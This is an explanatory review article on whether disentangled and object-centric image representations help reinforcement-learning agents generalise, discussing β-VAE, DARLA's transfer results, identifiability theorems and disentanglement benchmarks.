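# Do disentangled representations help agents generalise? Evidence from object-centric and factor-wise representation learning for control

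## What disentangled and object-centric representations are, and why they might help an agent

Disentangled and object-centric representations are two ways of organising the description that a machine-learning system computes from an image. A disentangled representation stores different properties of a scene, such as an object's colour and its position, in different numbers, while an object-centric representation stores different objects in different vectors. Researchers who build agents (systems that choose a sequence of actions, such as a robot controller or a game player) hope that this separation will let an agent learn from less data and cope with situations absent from its training. Simple arithmetic is enough to check the argument for this hope and the conditions under which it fails.

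### Agents that learn from images

An agent of this sort usually has two parts, an encoder and a policy. The encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a representation, which is a vector or a set of vectors. The policy is a rule, usually a second network, that turns the representation into an action, such as a command to a robot's joints. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels holds 49,152 numbers, which an encoder may reduce to ten.

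In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, the environment returns a numerical reward, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. Later rewards usually count for less, so training maximises the expected sum of γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Imitation learning uses demonstrations instead of rewards. These are recordings of what the camera showed and which action a person or an existing controller then took, and the policy is trained to choose the same actions. In both settings, engineers can train the encoder along with the policy, or train it beforehand on a separate collection of images and then freeze it. Freezing the encoder lets experimenters swap one representation for another without changing the rest of the agent.

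### One scene, three ways of dividing it

A factor of variation is a property of a scene that can change independently of the others. *DARLA* (Higgins, Pal and colleagues, 2017) likens the factors to the settings a graphics engine would need to draw the scene: an object's colour, scale and position, the lighting, and the geometry of the room. 3D Shapes, a standard collection of synthetic images, has six factors (floor colour, wall colour, object colour, scale, shape and orientation). The Edinburgh blog post *Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning* points out that the factors in an agent's images, by contrast, are correlated, because they evolve from one frame to the next and objects collide.

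A representation is disentangled when each of its parts depends on only one factor. The field has no agreed definition beyond this core idea, as Dittadi (2023) notes in *On the Generalization of Learned Structured Representations*. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022) give a strict definition in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*. If f(x) is the list of true factor values in image x, the encoder is disentangled when its output always equals D P f(x), where the matrix P reorders the list and the diagonal matrix D rescales each entry by a non-zero amount.

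Suppose the true values are position 3 and colour 1. An encoder that outputs (10, 6) has multiplied colour by ten, doubled position and swapped their order, and it counts as disentangled if it treats every image that way. An encoder that outputs the sum and the difference, (4, 2), is entangled. Informativeness, which is easily confused with disentanglement, is how accurately one can predict the true factors from the representation. The two encoders are equally informative, since the second output also gives the position, as half of 4 + 2, and the colour, as half of 4 − 2.

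Suppose a scene contains a table with a robot arm, a red cube on the left, a blue cube on the right and a lamp overhead. A representation by attribute factors describes it with one vector that has a fixed place for each attribute, such as the first cube's colour, the second cube's position and the lamp's brightness. If a third cube is added, either the existing entries must also carry information about it, which ends the disentanglement, or the vector needs new entries that the policy has never received. Dittadi gives this as a main reason for moving to object-centric representations.

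An object-centric description of the same table is a set of vectors called slots: one for the red cube, one for the blue cube, one or more for the arm, and perhaps one for the background. Slots are not assigned to particular objects in advance. In Slot Attention, for example, they compete to account for parts of the image. All slots share one format, so the entry for size means the same thing in every slot. Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that this shared format allows a relation such as "bigger than", or a skill such as grasping, to carry over from one object to another. The entries inside a slot may or may not be disentangled.

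A description by dynamics divides the scene according to what influences what. Planning theory formalises this as a factored Markov decision process. A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function and the probabilities of moving between states after each action. In the factored version, the state is a list of variables, and each variable's next value depends only on the action and a few "parent" variables, so the probability of the whole next state is a product of small terms. The reward is a sum of terms that each involve few variables. *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs* (Guestrin, Koller and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of an administrator who looks after computers connected in a ring and can reboot one per step. If nobody reboots it, a working machine stays up with probability 0.95 when its neighbour works and 0.475 when its neighbour has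 failed. Thirty machines have over a billion joint states, but 120 numbers, four probabilities per machine, describe how they fail and recover without a reboot.

On the tabletop, the red cube's next position depends on its current position and the gripper, and on the blue cube only if the two touch. The arm does not affect the lamp. Haramati, Daniel and Tamar (2024) build on this locality in *Entity-Centric Reinforcement Learning for Object Manipulation from Pixels*, representing each object as a separate component of the state. They also observe that different ways of dividing up a scene need not agree. A jointed arm counts as one entity and the cubes as separate ones because of how they move, which an encoder trained on still images can hardly learn. Whether a cube's colour matters depends on the task.

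### The counting argument and where it breaks

Suppose that an agent has to learn how valuable each situation is, value being the discounted reward it can expect from there on. A situation consists of a cube's colour (8 possibilities), its position (10) and the room (2). A table with one entry for each situation has 8 × 10 × 2 = 160 entries, and the agent must visit every one of them. If the value is a sum of one term for colour, one for position and one for room, the agent needs only 8 + 10 + 2 = 20 entries. (Strictly, 18 of them are free, since adding a constant to every colour term and subtracting it from every position term changes nothing.)

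The same sum also gives values for situations the agent has never met. Suppose that, in the same room, a red cube at position 1 is worth 7, a blue cube at position 1 is worth 4 and a red cube at position 2 is worth 9. A blue cube at position 2 must then be worth 4 + 9 − 7 = 6. The assumption that the factors' contributions add up therefore improves both sample efficiency, meaning how little experience the agent needs for a given performance, and success on new combinations. Each added factor widens the gap in size between the table and the sum. Five levels of lighting, for example, would raise the table to 800 entries and the sum to 25.

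Slots can further reduce the number of table entries an agent must learn. Two cubes with 80 colour-and-position pairs each have 6,400 joint configurations, and three have 512,000, if cubes are allowed to overlap. When the total value is the sum of one shared function applied to each cube, the agent needs only 80 entries for any number of cubes.

All of this depends on the value really being such a sum. A factored Markov decision process does not guarantee that, as Guestrin and colleagues stress and *Factored Value Iteration Converges* (2008) repeats. In the ring of computers, a failed machine endangers its neighbour at the next step, the neighbour's neighbour at the step after, and eventually the entire ring, so the long-run value of one machine's state depends on the states of the rest even though each single step is local. Values can still have exploitable structure. The survey *Decision-Theoretic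 Planning* (2011) reports a problem with 1.7 million states whose value function took only 178 distinct values, which a decision diagram stored in fewer than 2,200 internal nodes. But someone has to find that structure, and it may not consist of one term per factor.

For some rules the additive saving vanishes completely. Take "pick the odd one out", with three cubes of which two share a colour. Picking cube 1 is worth 1 if it is the odd one and 0 otherwise. Try to write this as A(colour of cube 1) + B(colour of cube 2) + C(colour of cube 3), using only red and blue:

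- For red, blue, blue the sum must be 1, and for blue, red, red it must also be 1. Together the two sums use each of the six terms once, so the six terms add up to 2.
- For red, red, blue the sum must be 0, and for blue, blue, red it must also be 0. These two sums also use each of the six terms once, so the six terms add up to 0.

No choice of terms satisfies both. With eight colours there are 3 × 8 × 7 = 168 arrangements, and a learner without a general rule has to store them all, however cleanly its encoder separates colour from position. A learner can avoid this by counting, for each cube, how many of the others differ from it in colour. The odd one scores 2 and the others score 1. The saving then comes from a built-in comparison between objects, which is an inductive bias (an assumption that makes a method prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well) of the policy,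 not the encoder.

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, prove a theorem about this kind of observation. They study models that read a fixed, cleanly structured representation through a trained linear layer. If the model can only add one value per component, it generalises perfectly on tasks such as adding hidden magnitudes, but cannot even fit the training examples for same-or-different judgements. Adding a random nonlinear layer before the trained one lets it fit any training set. For inputs with two components, though, its answer to an unseen pair is just one value for the first component plus one for the second, so it cannot extend an equivalence relation to new pairs. Even on additive tasks, the models may go wrong because they partly memorise the training examples or rely on accidental correlations in them. The theorem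 assumes fixed features, so it might not hold for networks that change their features during training, but on additive tasks, convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers behaved much as the theory predicts. Lippl and Stachenfeld conclude that disentangled representations are not sufficient for generalising to new combinations.

### Two ways for a policy to read a representation

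The most common policy network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP). It takes one vector, and its first layer computes many weighted sums over all the entries, so nothing in its design makes it exploit separate factors. If an encoder outputs a mixture of the factors, the first layer can use weights that undo the mixture and produce exactly the same sums.

Lachapelle and colleagues prove a version of this for linear predictors. A linear predictor fitted by maximum likelihood without any penalty makes identical predictions from disentangled features and from any invertible linear mixture of them. For MLPs, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?*, rely on a related property, that rotating the features in both the training and test data does not change the result of the learning procedure. When they randomly rotated the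 features of numerical tables, a residual network of the MLP family kept its accuracy, while methods based on decision trees, which split on one column at a time, fell below the neural networks. In the worst case, the number of examples that a rotation-insensitive learner needs grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features, because it has to rediscover the original axes before it can discard any of those features. So if an MLP policy receives ten perfectly separated factors and the task needs only two, the separation does not automatically make the other eight easier to ignore.

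A penalty on using many features can give disentangled representations an advantage. If the task depends on few factors, a sparse predictor fits well on disentangled features, but mixing the features spreads the relevant information over many entries, and the penalty then rules out the correct predictor. In the simulation by Lachapelle and colleagues, disentangled features with a sparsity penalty performed best when 5% of the factors mattered and training examples were very scarce. With plenty of examples, all the methods performed alike. These results concern linear mixing. An encoder may also mix factors in ways that a network needs many examples to undo, and a disentangled representation could then help simply because it is easier to decode.

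Slots are harder for an MLP to process. The engineer has to concatenate them into one vector of fixed length, and because slots have no fixed order, the same five objects can appear in 120 different orders. What the network learns about a cube in the first slot may not apply to the same cube in the fourth, and a network built for five slots has no input for a sixth object.

Attention avoids this by treating the slots as an unordered set. Three learned matrices, shared by all slots, turn each slot into three vectors called a query, a key and a value. The match between one slot's query and another slot's key sets a weight, and the output for each slot is the weighted average of all the values. A final step pools the outputs into one vector, from which the policy computes the action. With such pooling, as in the policy of Haramati and colleagues, reordering the slots leaves the action unchanged.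 Adding an object requires no new weights, and comparing slots in pairs suits rules like the odd one out. Attention therefore uses the separation between objects, but it has no built-in use for the separation of attributes inside a slot, because the three matrices mix a slot's entries as freely as the first layer of an MLP does.

### What a test can change

"Out-of-distribution" (OOD) means only that the test differs from the training data in some stated way, and some differences are much harder to handle than others. *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes conditions that are new only to the policy (OOD1) from those that are also new to the encoder (OOD2). The table lists these as policy-only shift and encoder shift, along with three other kinds of test.

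| Kind of test | What is new | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-only shift | A condition that the encoder's training images contained and the policy's training did not | The encoder trained on eight cube colours and the policy on four of them; the test uses the other four |
| Encoder shift | A condition absent from the training of both | A cube in a ninth colour |
| New combination | A pairing of familiar values | Red cubes always lay on the left and blue ones on the right; the test swaps them |
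| New number of objects | The count | Three cubes in training, six in the test |
| Changed dynamics | How things respond to actions | The same cube on a more slippery table |

The argument for separation is most direct under a policy-only shift. If colour has its own entry, an unfamiliar colour alters that entry but not the position entries, though the policy must still have learned to ignore colour. Under an encoder shift, the position entries may change too, because an encoder that never trained on purple won't necessarily represent it in the colour entry alone. A new combination, like the oranges and apples that swap rooms in *DARLA*, requires the additive reasoning above. It may also be a policy-only shift or an encoder shift, depending on which images the encoder trained on. A new number of objects requires a policy that accepts sets of any size. "Compositional generalisation" covers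 both new combinations and new numbers, although Haramati and colleagues use the term only for numbers. If the dynamics change, as with the slippery table, the encoder may represent every frame correctly while the policy pushes too hard. Higgins and colleagues assume that dynamics and rewards stay much the same between training and test.

A better score on any of these tests does not show what caused the improvement. An encoder that separates factors well may also preserve more information than other encoders, or have been trained on more varied images. Experiments also often pair slots with an attention policy but give the vector they are compared with to an MLP. In a reaching task, Träuble and colleagues found a weak correlation between disentanglement and OOD1 reward, but it disappeared once they adjusted for informativeness. A cleaner control would be to multiply a disentangled representation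 by an invertible matrix, which mixes the factors without losing information, and retrain the same policy on the result. Without such a control, the reader has to consider whether the agent benefited from the separation or from something that came with it.

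## DARLA: disentangled vision for transfer in 3D rooms and a robot arm

In 2017, Higgins and colleagues at DeepMind published DARLA (DisentAngled Representation Learning Agent), the first large experiment presented as evidence that disentanglement helps an agent cope with new conditions. As far as they knew, the case for separating factors had until then been purely theoretical. They reported that an agent with a disentangled encoder earned several times the reward of an ordinary agent in rearranged 3D rooms, and slightly more on a robot arm. Their experiments don't establish how much of this gain came from the disentanglement itself.

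### Three stages

In the first stage, "learn to see", an agent moves about without reward, and an encoder learns from the unlabelled images the agent collects. In the second, "learn to act", Higgins and colleagues freeze the encoder and use reinforcement learning to train a policy on its output under one set of conditions, the source domain. In the third, "transfer", they move the agent to changed conditions, the target domain, and measure its reward with no further training.

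DARLA freezes the encoder because reward can teach an agent the wrong features. For example, oranges might earn a reward and always lie in blue rooms, while apples earn a penalty and always lie in red rooms. An encoder trained on reward may form a single feature for "orange in a blue room", which works until the fruits swap rooms. An encoder already trained on images of both fruits in both rooms can represent fruit and room separately, so the policy can ignore the room.

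Even with separate inputs for the room and the fruit, the policy could rely on either, because in this example both predict the reward equally well. This was less of a risk in the actual experiment, because each training room contained both rewarded and penalised objects. The method also assumes that the first-stage images cover enough values and combinations of the factors, and that the factors vary independently in them. Higgins and colleagues designed their image collection to meet both conditions.

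### What β does to a representation

The encoder comes from a β-VAE, which Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, developed from the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE is a pair of networks: an encoder compresses an image into a few numbers called latents, and a decoder rebuilds the image from them. For each latent the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from the normal distribution with those values. Training maximises

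E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the image, z the sampled latents, q(z|x) the distribution that the encoder outputs, and p(z) a fixed reference distribution in which every latent independently has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The first term is the average log-probability that the decoder assigns to the original image, so accurate reconstructions raise it. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far q(z|x) is from p(z). For a single latent, the divergence equals ½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1).

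A latent with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image adds nothing to the divergence and carries no information. One with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 adds 3.8 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). In an ordinary VAE, β is 1. The β-VAE paper derives the formula from the problem of reconstructing the images as well as possible while keeping the divergence below a limit. β is the multiplier on that constraint, so raising it amounts to tightening the limit.

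At β = 175, the value DARLA used for the robot arm, the latent with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 improves the objective only if it raises the log-probability of the image by more than 666. At β = 1, the threshold is 3.8. The encoder therefore drops any detail that improves the reconstruction by less than the β-weighted KL penalty for encoding it.

*Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018), published a year after DARLA, proposed an explanation for why a high β should also separate the factors. In this account, each latent is a noisy channel with its own noise level, and some factors must be encoded more precisely than others. Suppose position and colour vary independently across the images, each with variance 1, and a good reconstruction requires position to within 0.1 but colour only to within 0.5. With one latent per factor, the encoder can set σ to 0.1 for position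 and 0.5 for colour, which gives an average KL term of 2.3 + 0.8 = 3.1 nats.

If the encoder instead stores (position + colour)/√2 in one latent and (position − colour)/√2 in the other, the noise in each latent affects both factors equally. Keeping position accurate to 0.1 then takes at least 2 × 2.3 = 4.6 nats, with σ = 0.1 in both latents, and makes colour more precise than it needs to be. This is 1.5 nats more than storing the factors separately, which a β of 175 turns into a penalty of about 260 for mixing them.

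If both factors needed the same precision, however, the β-weighted penalty would be the same for both encoders and would not favour the one that separates the factors. Burgess and colleagues offered their account as a hypothesis, and a later impossibility theorem showed that no method is guaranteed to find the true factors from unlabelled images without further assumptions.

Two small experiments support the account. On images of a single blob that moved horizontally and vertically, an ordinary VAE spread the two coordinates over four latents, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two. Burgess and colleagues also gave a simplified model the true factors of some simple shapes and gradually increased how much information it could pass on. At 3.1 nats the reconstructions showed only position. Size had appeared by 7.3 nats, shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. The factors therefore differ in how much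 they help the decoder reconstruct the image, but the experiment doesn't show that a β-VAE would discover them, because the model was given them.

### Objects that disappeared

The same ordering caused trouble in DeepMind Lab, a 3D game environment that the agent sees in first person. When β was high enough to separate the factors, the reconstructions showed the room without its objects, and the reward in this task depended entirely on those objects. The first term of the objective compares images pixel by pixel, and a hat that covers 10 × 10 pixels makes up 1.4% of an 84 × 84 frame. An encoder that leaves out the hat loses little accuracy and avoids the whole penalty for encoding it, whereas the wall colour affects a large part of the picture.

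Higgins and colleagues repaired this by changing what the reconstruction had to match. They trained a second network, a denoising autoencoder, to restore images in which they had blacked out a random rectangle. They then froze this network, passed both the original image x and the β-VAE's reconstruction x̂ through it, and compared the features J(x) and J(x̂) in one of its layers:

−E‖J(x̂) − J(x)‖² − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

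To fill in a blacked-out region, a network needs features that reflect what the scene contains. Leaving out a hat can therefore change the features more than the hat's share of the pixels would suggest. The encoder did capture the objects when trained with this loss.

The new loss has a different scale, so β values are not comparable between the two environments. In the rooms, β was 1 for the disentangled encoder and 0.1 for the entangled one. On the arm, where Higgins and colleagues kept the pixel loss, the values were 175 and 1, respectively. They chose β largely by eye, changing one latent at a time and checking whether only one property of the reconstructed image changed.

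### The rooms and the arm

The game had two room colours and four kinds of object. Each can or balloon that the agent collected was worth +1, each hat or cake −1, and an episode lasted at most 60 seconds. The policy trained on three of the four arrangements:

| Room | Hats and cans | Cakes and balloons |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Policy training | Policy training |
| Pink | Test only | Policy training |

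To succeed in the test, the agent had to keep collecting cans and avoiding hats in a room where its policy had not been trained with either object, although training had covered the room and the objects separately. The encoder, however, had trained on images of every object in every room, which Higgins and colleagues considered necessary for it to learn that rooms and objects are independent. The only combination missing from its images was hats and cans together in the pink room. The test is therefore close to a policy-only shift (OOD1).

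In the second task, a Jaco robot arm with nine controllable joints had to reach for an object. The encoder trained on 4 million frames from the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which the arm reached for phantom targets at random positions so that its position was independent of the visible object's. The policy then trained in the same simulator, with a new object colour, table colour and camera placement in every episode. It could earn a reward of up to 1 per step for 150 steps.

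One test ran in simulation, with held-out object colours and camera placements that barely overlapped with the earlier ones. The other used the real arm, where there were shadows, reflections and multiple light sources. Both are encoder shifts (OOD2), so they are in principle harder than the room test.

The new colours were still a mild challenge. Higgins and colleagues excluded from training a ball around each of ten colours, with a radius of 10% of the range. These balls fill at most about 4% of the colour space, so the encoder was trained on colours close to the test colours. The unfamiliar camera placements were probably harder.

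### Rewards in the new conditions

Higgins and colleagues combined the encoders with three reinforcement learning algorithms in the rooms. DQN (Deep Q-Network) estimates the value of each action from stored experience, some of it gathered under older versions of the policy. A3C (Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic) runs many copies of the agent in parallel and learns from what the current policy does. Episodic control (EC) keeps a table of past situations and values an action by averaging the returns that followed it in the ten most similar situations. They used only A3C on the arm.

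The entangled version of DARLA used the same architecture and images but a lower β. The denoising version replaced the β-VAE's encoder with that of a denoising autoencoder. UNREAL, an A3C agent with additional prediction tasks, averaged a reward of only 4.13 ± 3.95 per episode in the new room arrangement. The table gives the average reward per episode in the target domain for the other agents.

| Test | Ordinary agent | Entangled encoder | Denoising encoder | DARLA | DARLA, encoder fine-tuned |
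|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms, DQN | 1.86 ± 3.91 | 3.45 ± 4.47 | 7.83 ± 4.47 | 10.25 ± 5.46 | 13.36 ± 5.80 |
| Rooms, A3C | 5.32 ± 3.36 | 15.66 ± 5.19 | 6.74 ± 2.81 | 19.70 ± 5.43 | 1.40 ± 2.16 |
| Rooms, EC | −0.41 ± 4.21 | 5.69 ± 3.73 | 5.59 ± 3.37 | 11.41 ± 3.52 | – |
| Simulated arm | 97.64 ± 9.02 | 84.77 ± 4.42 | 85.15 ± 7.43 | 100.85 ± 2.92 | 86.59 ± 5.53 |
| Real arm | 94.56 ± 3.55 | 59.99 ± 15.05 | 100.72 ± 4.70 | 108.20 ± 5.97 | 99.25 ± 2.30 |

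DARLA with a frozen encoder beat the entangled and denoising versions in every row. All three had learned from the same images, so extra visual experience cannot explain DARLA's lead over the other two.

The paper's headline result is a median improvement of 270.3%. This matches the A3C result in the rooms, where DARLA scored 19.70 and the ordinary agent 5.32. The ordinary agent had no pre-trained encoder, so the improvement includes whatever pre-training and freezing contributed, as well as any effect of disentanglement. The relevant comparison here is with the entangled encoder, over which the five gains range from 19% to 197%, with a median of 80%.

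DARLA's lead over the best alternative was much smaller on the arm. In simulation, it scored only 3% higher than the ordinary agent, which did better than the entangled and denoising versions. The ordinary agent probably did well because it had also trained with changing colours and cameras and had learned to tolerate them. On the real arm, DARLA scored 80% higher than the entangled version but only 7% higher than the denoising one, which was not trained to separate factors.

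### What could have produced the gains

DARLA's disentangled encoder used only 8 of its 32 latents on the robot arm and 20 in the 3D rooms, while the entangled and denoising encoders used all 32. Higgins and colleagues called DARLA's success surprising for this reason. The difference also makes it unlikely that DARLA succeeded simply because its encoder preserved more of each image.

DARLA's better transfer may also come from discarding detail. A higher β both separates factors and removes detail, and a policy cannot come to depend on details it never receives. The entangled encoder differed from DARLA's in both respects. The paper does not separate these effects by retraining the policy on an invertible mixture of DARLA's latents.

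Part of the lead may also have nothing to do with transfer, because DARLA was already ahead on the source task, where it learned faster than the entangled and denoising versions and ended with higher rewards. This is evidence of better sample efficiency, but it also means that the target rewards depend on both how good each policy was before transfer and how much it lost in transfer.

Higgins and colleagues also tested directly whether disentanglement is linked to transfer. They trained encoders with different values of β, scored each for disentanglement, and measured the reward that an episodic-control agent using that encoder obtained in the withheld room arrangement. The correlation between disentanglement score and reward was 0.6 (p < 0.001), which corresponds to 36% of the variance in reward.

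The disentanglement score, however, was itself a test on new combinations. A linear classifier was trained to identify the room and the object in some of the eight pairings, and the score was its accuracy on the others. An encoder that supports new pairings in classification also tends to support them in control. This helps when choosing an encoder, but it does not show that separate factors cause the better transfer.

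Neither measurement depends on whether each factor has its own latent. Rotating the encoder's output mixes all its entries, but a linear classifier can undo the rotation in its weights. Episodic control looks up the nearest stored situations, and rotation does not change Euclidean distances. Higgins and colleagues acknowledge that their score captures disentanglement only "up to linearity". In the reaching task of Träuble and colleagues, the corresponding correlation did not hold once they adjusted for informativeness.

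Fine-tuning the encoder during policy training had opposite effects on A3C and DQN, which is harder to explain. A3C's reward in the new room arrangement fell from 19.70 to 1.40, and it fell in both arm tests too. Higgins and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the source domain, which fits the argument for freezing. But fine-tuning raised DQN's reward from 10.25 to 13.36, the best DQN result in the table, so freezing is not always necessary. The paper does not report whether the fine-tuned encoders remained disentangled, so it is unclear whether the DQN agent kept the separate factors or did well without them. Higgins and colleagues left this "curious effect" to future work.

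### DARLA on the road

Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2021) got mixed results when they tested DARLA against their own method in *Domain Adaptation In Reinforcement Learning Via Latent Unified State Representation*. They first used CarRacing, a simple driving game. With β = 30, DARLA kept 98% and 96% of its original score on two recoloured tracks, while an agent with an ordinary VAE kept 76% and 35%. On two tracks that also contained new patterns, such as a red blob at a fixed place on the screen, DARLA's score fell below zero, while the ordinary VAE agent kept 59% and 27%. DARLA's performance also depended heavily on β. On the second recoloured track, it kept only 30% of its score with β = 10 and 27% with β = 100.

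In CARLA, a more realistic driving simulator, the agents trained in the evening and then drove at noon and in heavy rain. DARLA's score dropped from 842 to 194 at noon and 188 in rain, while the ordinary VAE's dropped from 1,114 to 674 and 846. Xing and colleagues suspect that DARLA discarded too much information, which would hurt more in complicated street scenes than in a cartoon-like game. The gap is wide, but the exact figures are uncertain because they evaluated only the best of three models per method, over ten episodes.

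Researchers still use the β-VAE. *Disentangled World Models* (2025) builds one into an agent that transfers knowledge from distracting videos. The agent also learns a world model, which predicts how the agent's representation will change after an action. On a drawer-closing task with altered textures, this agent succeeded 77% of the time, compared with 37% for the better of two competing agents. Those agents differ from it in ways other than the β-VAE, so the gap does not isolate the effect of disentanglement. When the β-VAE had too few latents, it disentangled less well and the agent performed worse.

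## Laboratory tests of disentangling encoders: finding factors without labels and coping with new combinations

DARLA's design assumes that an encoder can find the factors of variation in unlabelled images and that separating those factors helps with new combinations of them. Researchers have since tested both assumptions without an agent, using synthetic images whose true factors are known. The results are mostly discouraging. Unlabelled images alone do not determine the factors, and encoders that separate the factors almost perfectly can still fail on combinations absent from their training data, particularly when two factors affect the same pixels.

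### Why unlabelled images do not determine the factors

Suppose a program draws an object's position z₁ and colour z₂ independently, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and then renders the image. Rotating the two factors by 45 degrees gives two new variables:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₁ and u₂ each have mean 0 and variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance means independence, so u₁ and u₂ have the same distribution as position and colour. A second program could draw u₁ and u₂, undo the rotation and render the image as before, and it would produce every image as often as the first program does. Increasing the position by 1 while keeping the colour fixed changes both u₁ and u₂ by 0.71, so an encoder that outputs them is entangled with respect to position and colour. The program that produced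 the data cannot be identified from any number of images.

In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that the problem extends beyond Gaussians to any two or more independent factors with a probability density. Infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the factors' distribution unchanged while making every new variable depend on every old one. With uniform factors, for example, one can convert each factor to a Gaussian, rotate, and convert back. A method that receives only images cannot distinguish the original factors from the transformed ones, so its output must be entangled with respect to at least one of the two sets.

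The theorem covers arbitrary image-generating processes, so a method may still succeed if its built-in assumptions fit the data. Burgess and colleagues' explanation of the β-VAE relies on such a fit, since it holds only if the factors need different levels of precision.

### Two scores for disentanglement

Most scores for comparing encoders require the true factors. For each factor, the mutual information gap (MIG) takes the two latents that carry the most information about it and divides the difference between their mutual information with the factor by the factor's entropy. The score is the average over all factors. To compute DCI disentanglement, researchers fit a predictor that recovers the factors from the latents, and use its weights to measure how important each latent is for each factor. If a latent's importance is spread over K factors with shares p₁ to p_K, its score is 1 − H(p)/log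 K, where H is the entropy. With two factors, a latent with shares of 0.9 for position and 0.1 for colour scores 0.53, and one with equal shares scores 0. The overall score is an average over latents, weighted by importance.

The rotated encoder above scores 0 on both measures, although it is perfectly informative. But the measures can disagree. If an encoder stores position twice, in two latents, and colour in a third, DCI disentanglement is 1 because every latent responds to a single factor, but MIG is only 0.5 because the two position latents are tied. Locatello and colleagues found that the two scores usually ranked encoders similarly, but a longer version of their study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), warns of systematic differences between metrics.

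### Twelve thousand encoders

Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, combining six methods with six regularisation strengths, seven datasets and 50 random seeds. The seed determines the random choices in training, such as the initial weights. All six methods modify the VAE objective. Besides the β-VAE, they include AnnealedVAE, which gradually raises the amount of information the latents may carry. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise statistical dependence between latents, and two versions of DIP-VAE do so in a simpler way. The datasets were dSprites, which shows white shapes on a black background, three harder variants of it, and images of cars, toys and simple 3D rooms. Every model used the same convolutional architecture with ten latents.

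On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. Differences between seeds were often large enough for a poor setting to outscore a good one, and no method was consistently best.

Without labels, Locatello and colleagues could not reliably identify the good runs either. Reconstruction error and KL divergence did not consistently track disentanglement. They also tried reusing settings that had scored best in another case. With the same dataset and metric but a new seed, the result matched or beat a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials. On a different dataset the figure was 59.3%, and with a different metric as well it was 54.9%, little better than chance. Choosing β by eye, as Higgins and colleagues did for DARLA, avoids this difficulty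 but is a form of supervision.

Another problem was that most of the penalties act on the random samples of the latents that the decoder receives during training, while a later network usually receives the latents' mean μ. Stronger regularisation made the samples less correlated but generally made the means more correlated. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises the means directly.

### Correlated factors and other assumptions

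Penalising dependence between latents can do harm when the true factors are dependent. Suppose position and colour are Gaussian with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, because red cubes mostly lie on one side of the table. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE penalise total correlation, which is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of the latents and the product of their separate distributions. For the true factors, it equals −½ ln(1 − 0.8²) = 0.51 nats. The rotated variables u₁ and u₂ now have variances of 1.8 and 0.2, but their covariance is still 0. Their total correlation is therefore 0, so the entangled encoder receives a lower penalty than the correct one.

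Experimental results support this. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, cite an earlier study in which the latents of unsupervised disentangling models reflected the correlations in their training images. This matters for agents because many factors in the images they see are correlated.

Other methods replace independence with assumptions about how images are related or how they are drawn. Ada-GVAE trains on pairs of images that share the values of some factors. It encodes both images, treats the latents that differ least as shared, and averages those over the pair. If only position has changed, averaging a latent that mixes colour with position loses information the decoder needs, but averaging a separate colour latent does not. In *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2020),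 Ada-GVAE worked best when exactly one factor changed per pair. As more factors changed, its results came closer to those of an ordinary β-VAE. An agent could use consecutive video frames as pairs, but many factors may change at once if the camera moves.

| Assumption | Method | How it enters training | When it fails or falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors are independent | FactorVAE, β-TCVAE | Penalty on total correlation | Factors are correlated |
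| Paired images share factors | Ada-GVAE | Averaging of the latents that differ least | Most factors change within a pair |
| Few factors change much between frames | SlowVAE | Prior that favours sparse changes | Many factors change together |
| Some factors are categories | CascadeVAE | Discrete latents alongside continuous ones | A familiar shape appears in a new position |
| An image is a sum of separate parts | Additive decoder | One decoder per block of latents, with the outputs added | Objects overlap |

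Under some of these assumptions, one can prove that a method finds the true factors. But Schott and colleagues point out that such guarantees for weakly supervised methods hold only on the training distribution and with unlimited data, so they do not cover new combinations of factors.

### Learning faster from separate factors

Even if an encoder has found the factors, a later network may not learn any faster from them. Locatello and colleagues trained simple classifiers to recover the true factors from each representation and divided the accuracy after 100 examples by the accuracy after 10,000. Encoders with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio. On dSprites and its variants, disentanglement correlated with higher accuracy, but Locatello and colleagues could not tell whether this was because the factors were separated or because the encoders were more informative.

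The main contrary evidence comes from a harder task. In *Are Disentangled Representations Helpful for Abstract Visual Reasoning?* (2019), van Steenkiste, Schmidhuber and colleagues trained 3,600 reasoning models on the outputs of 360 encoders. The models solved puzzles based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the solver must work out the rule behind a grid of pictures and choose the missing one. Disentangled representations improved performance and, in particular, helped the models learn faster from fewer samples.

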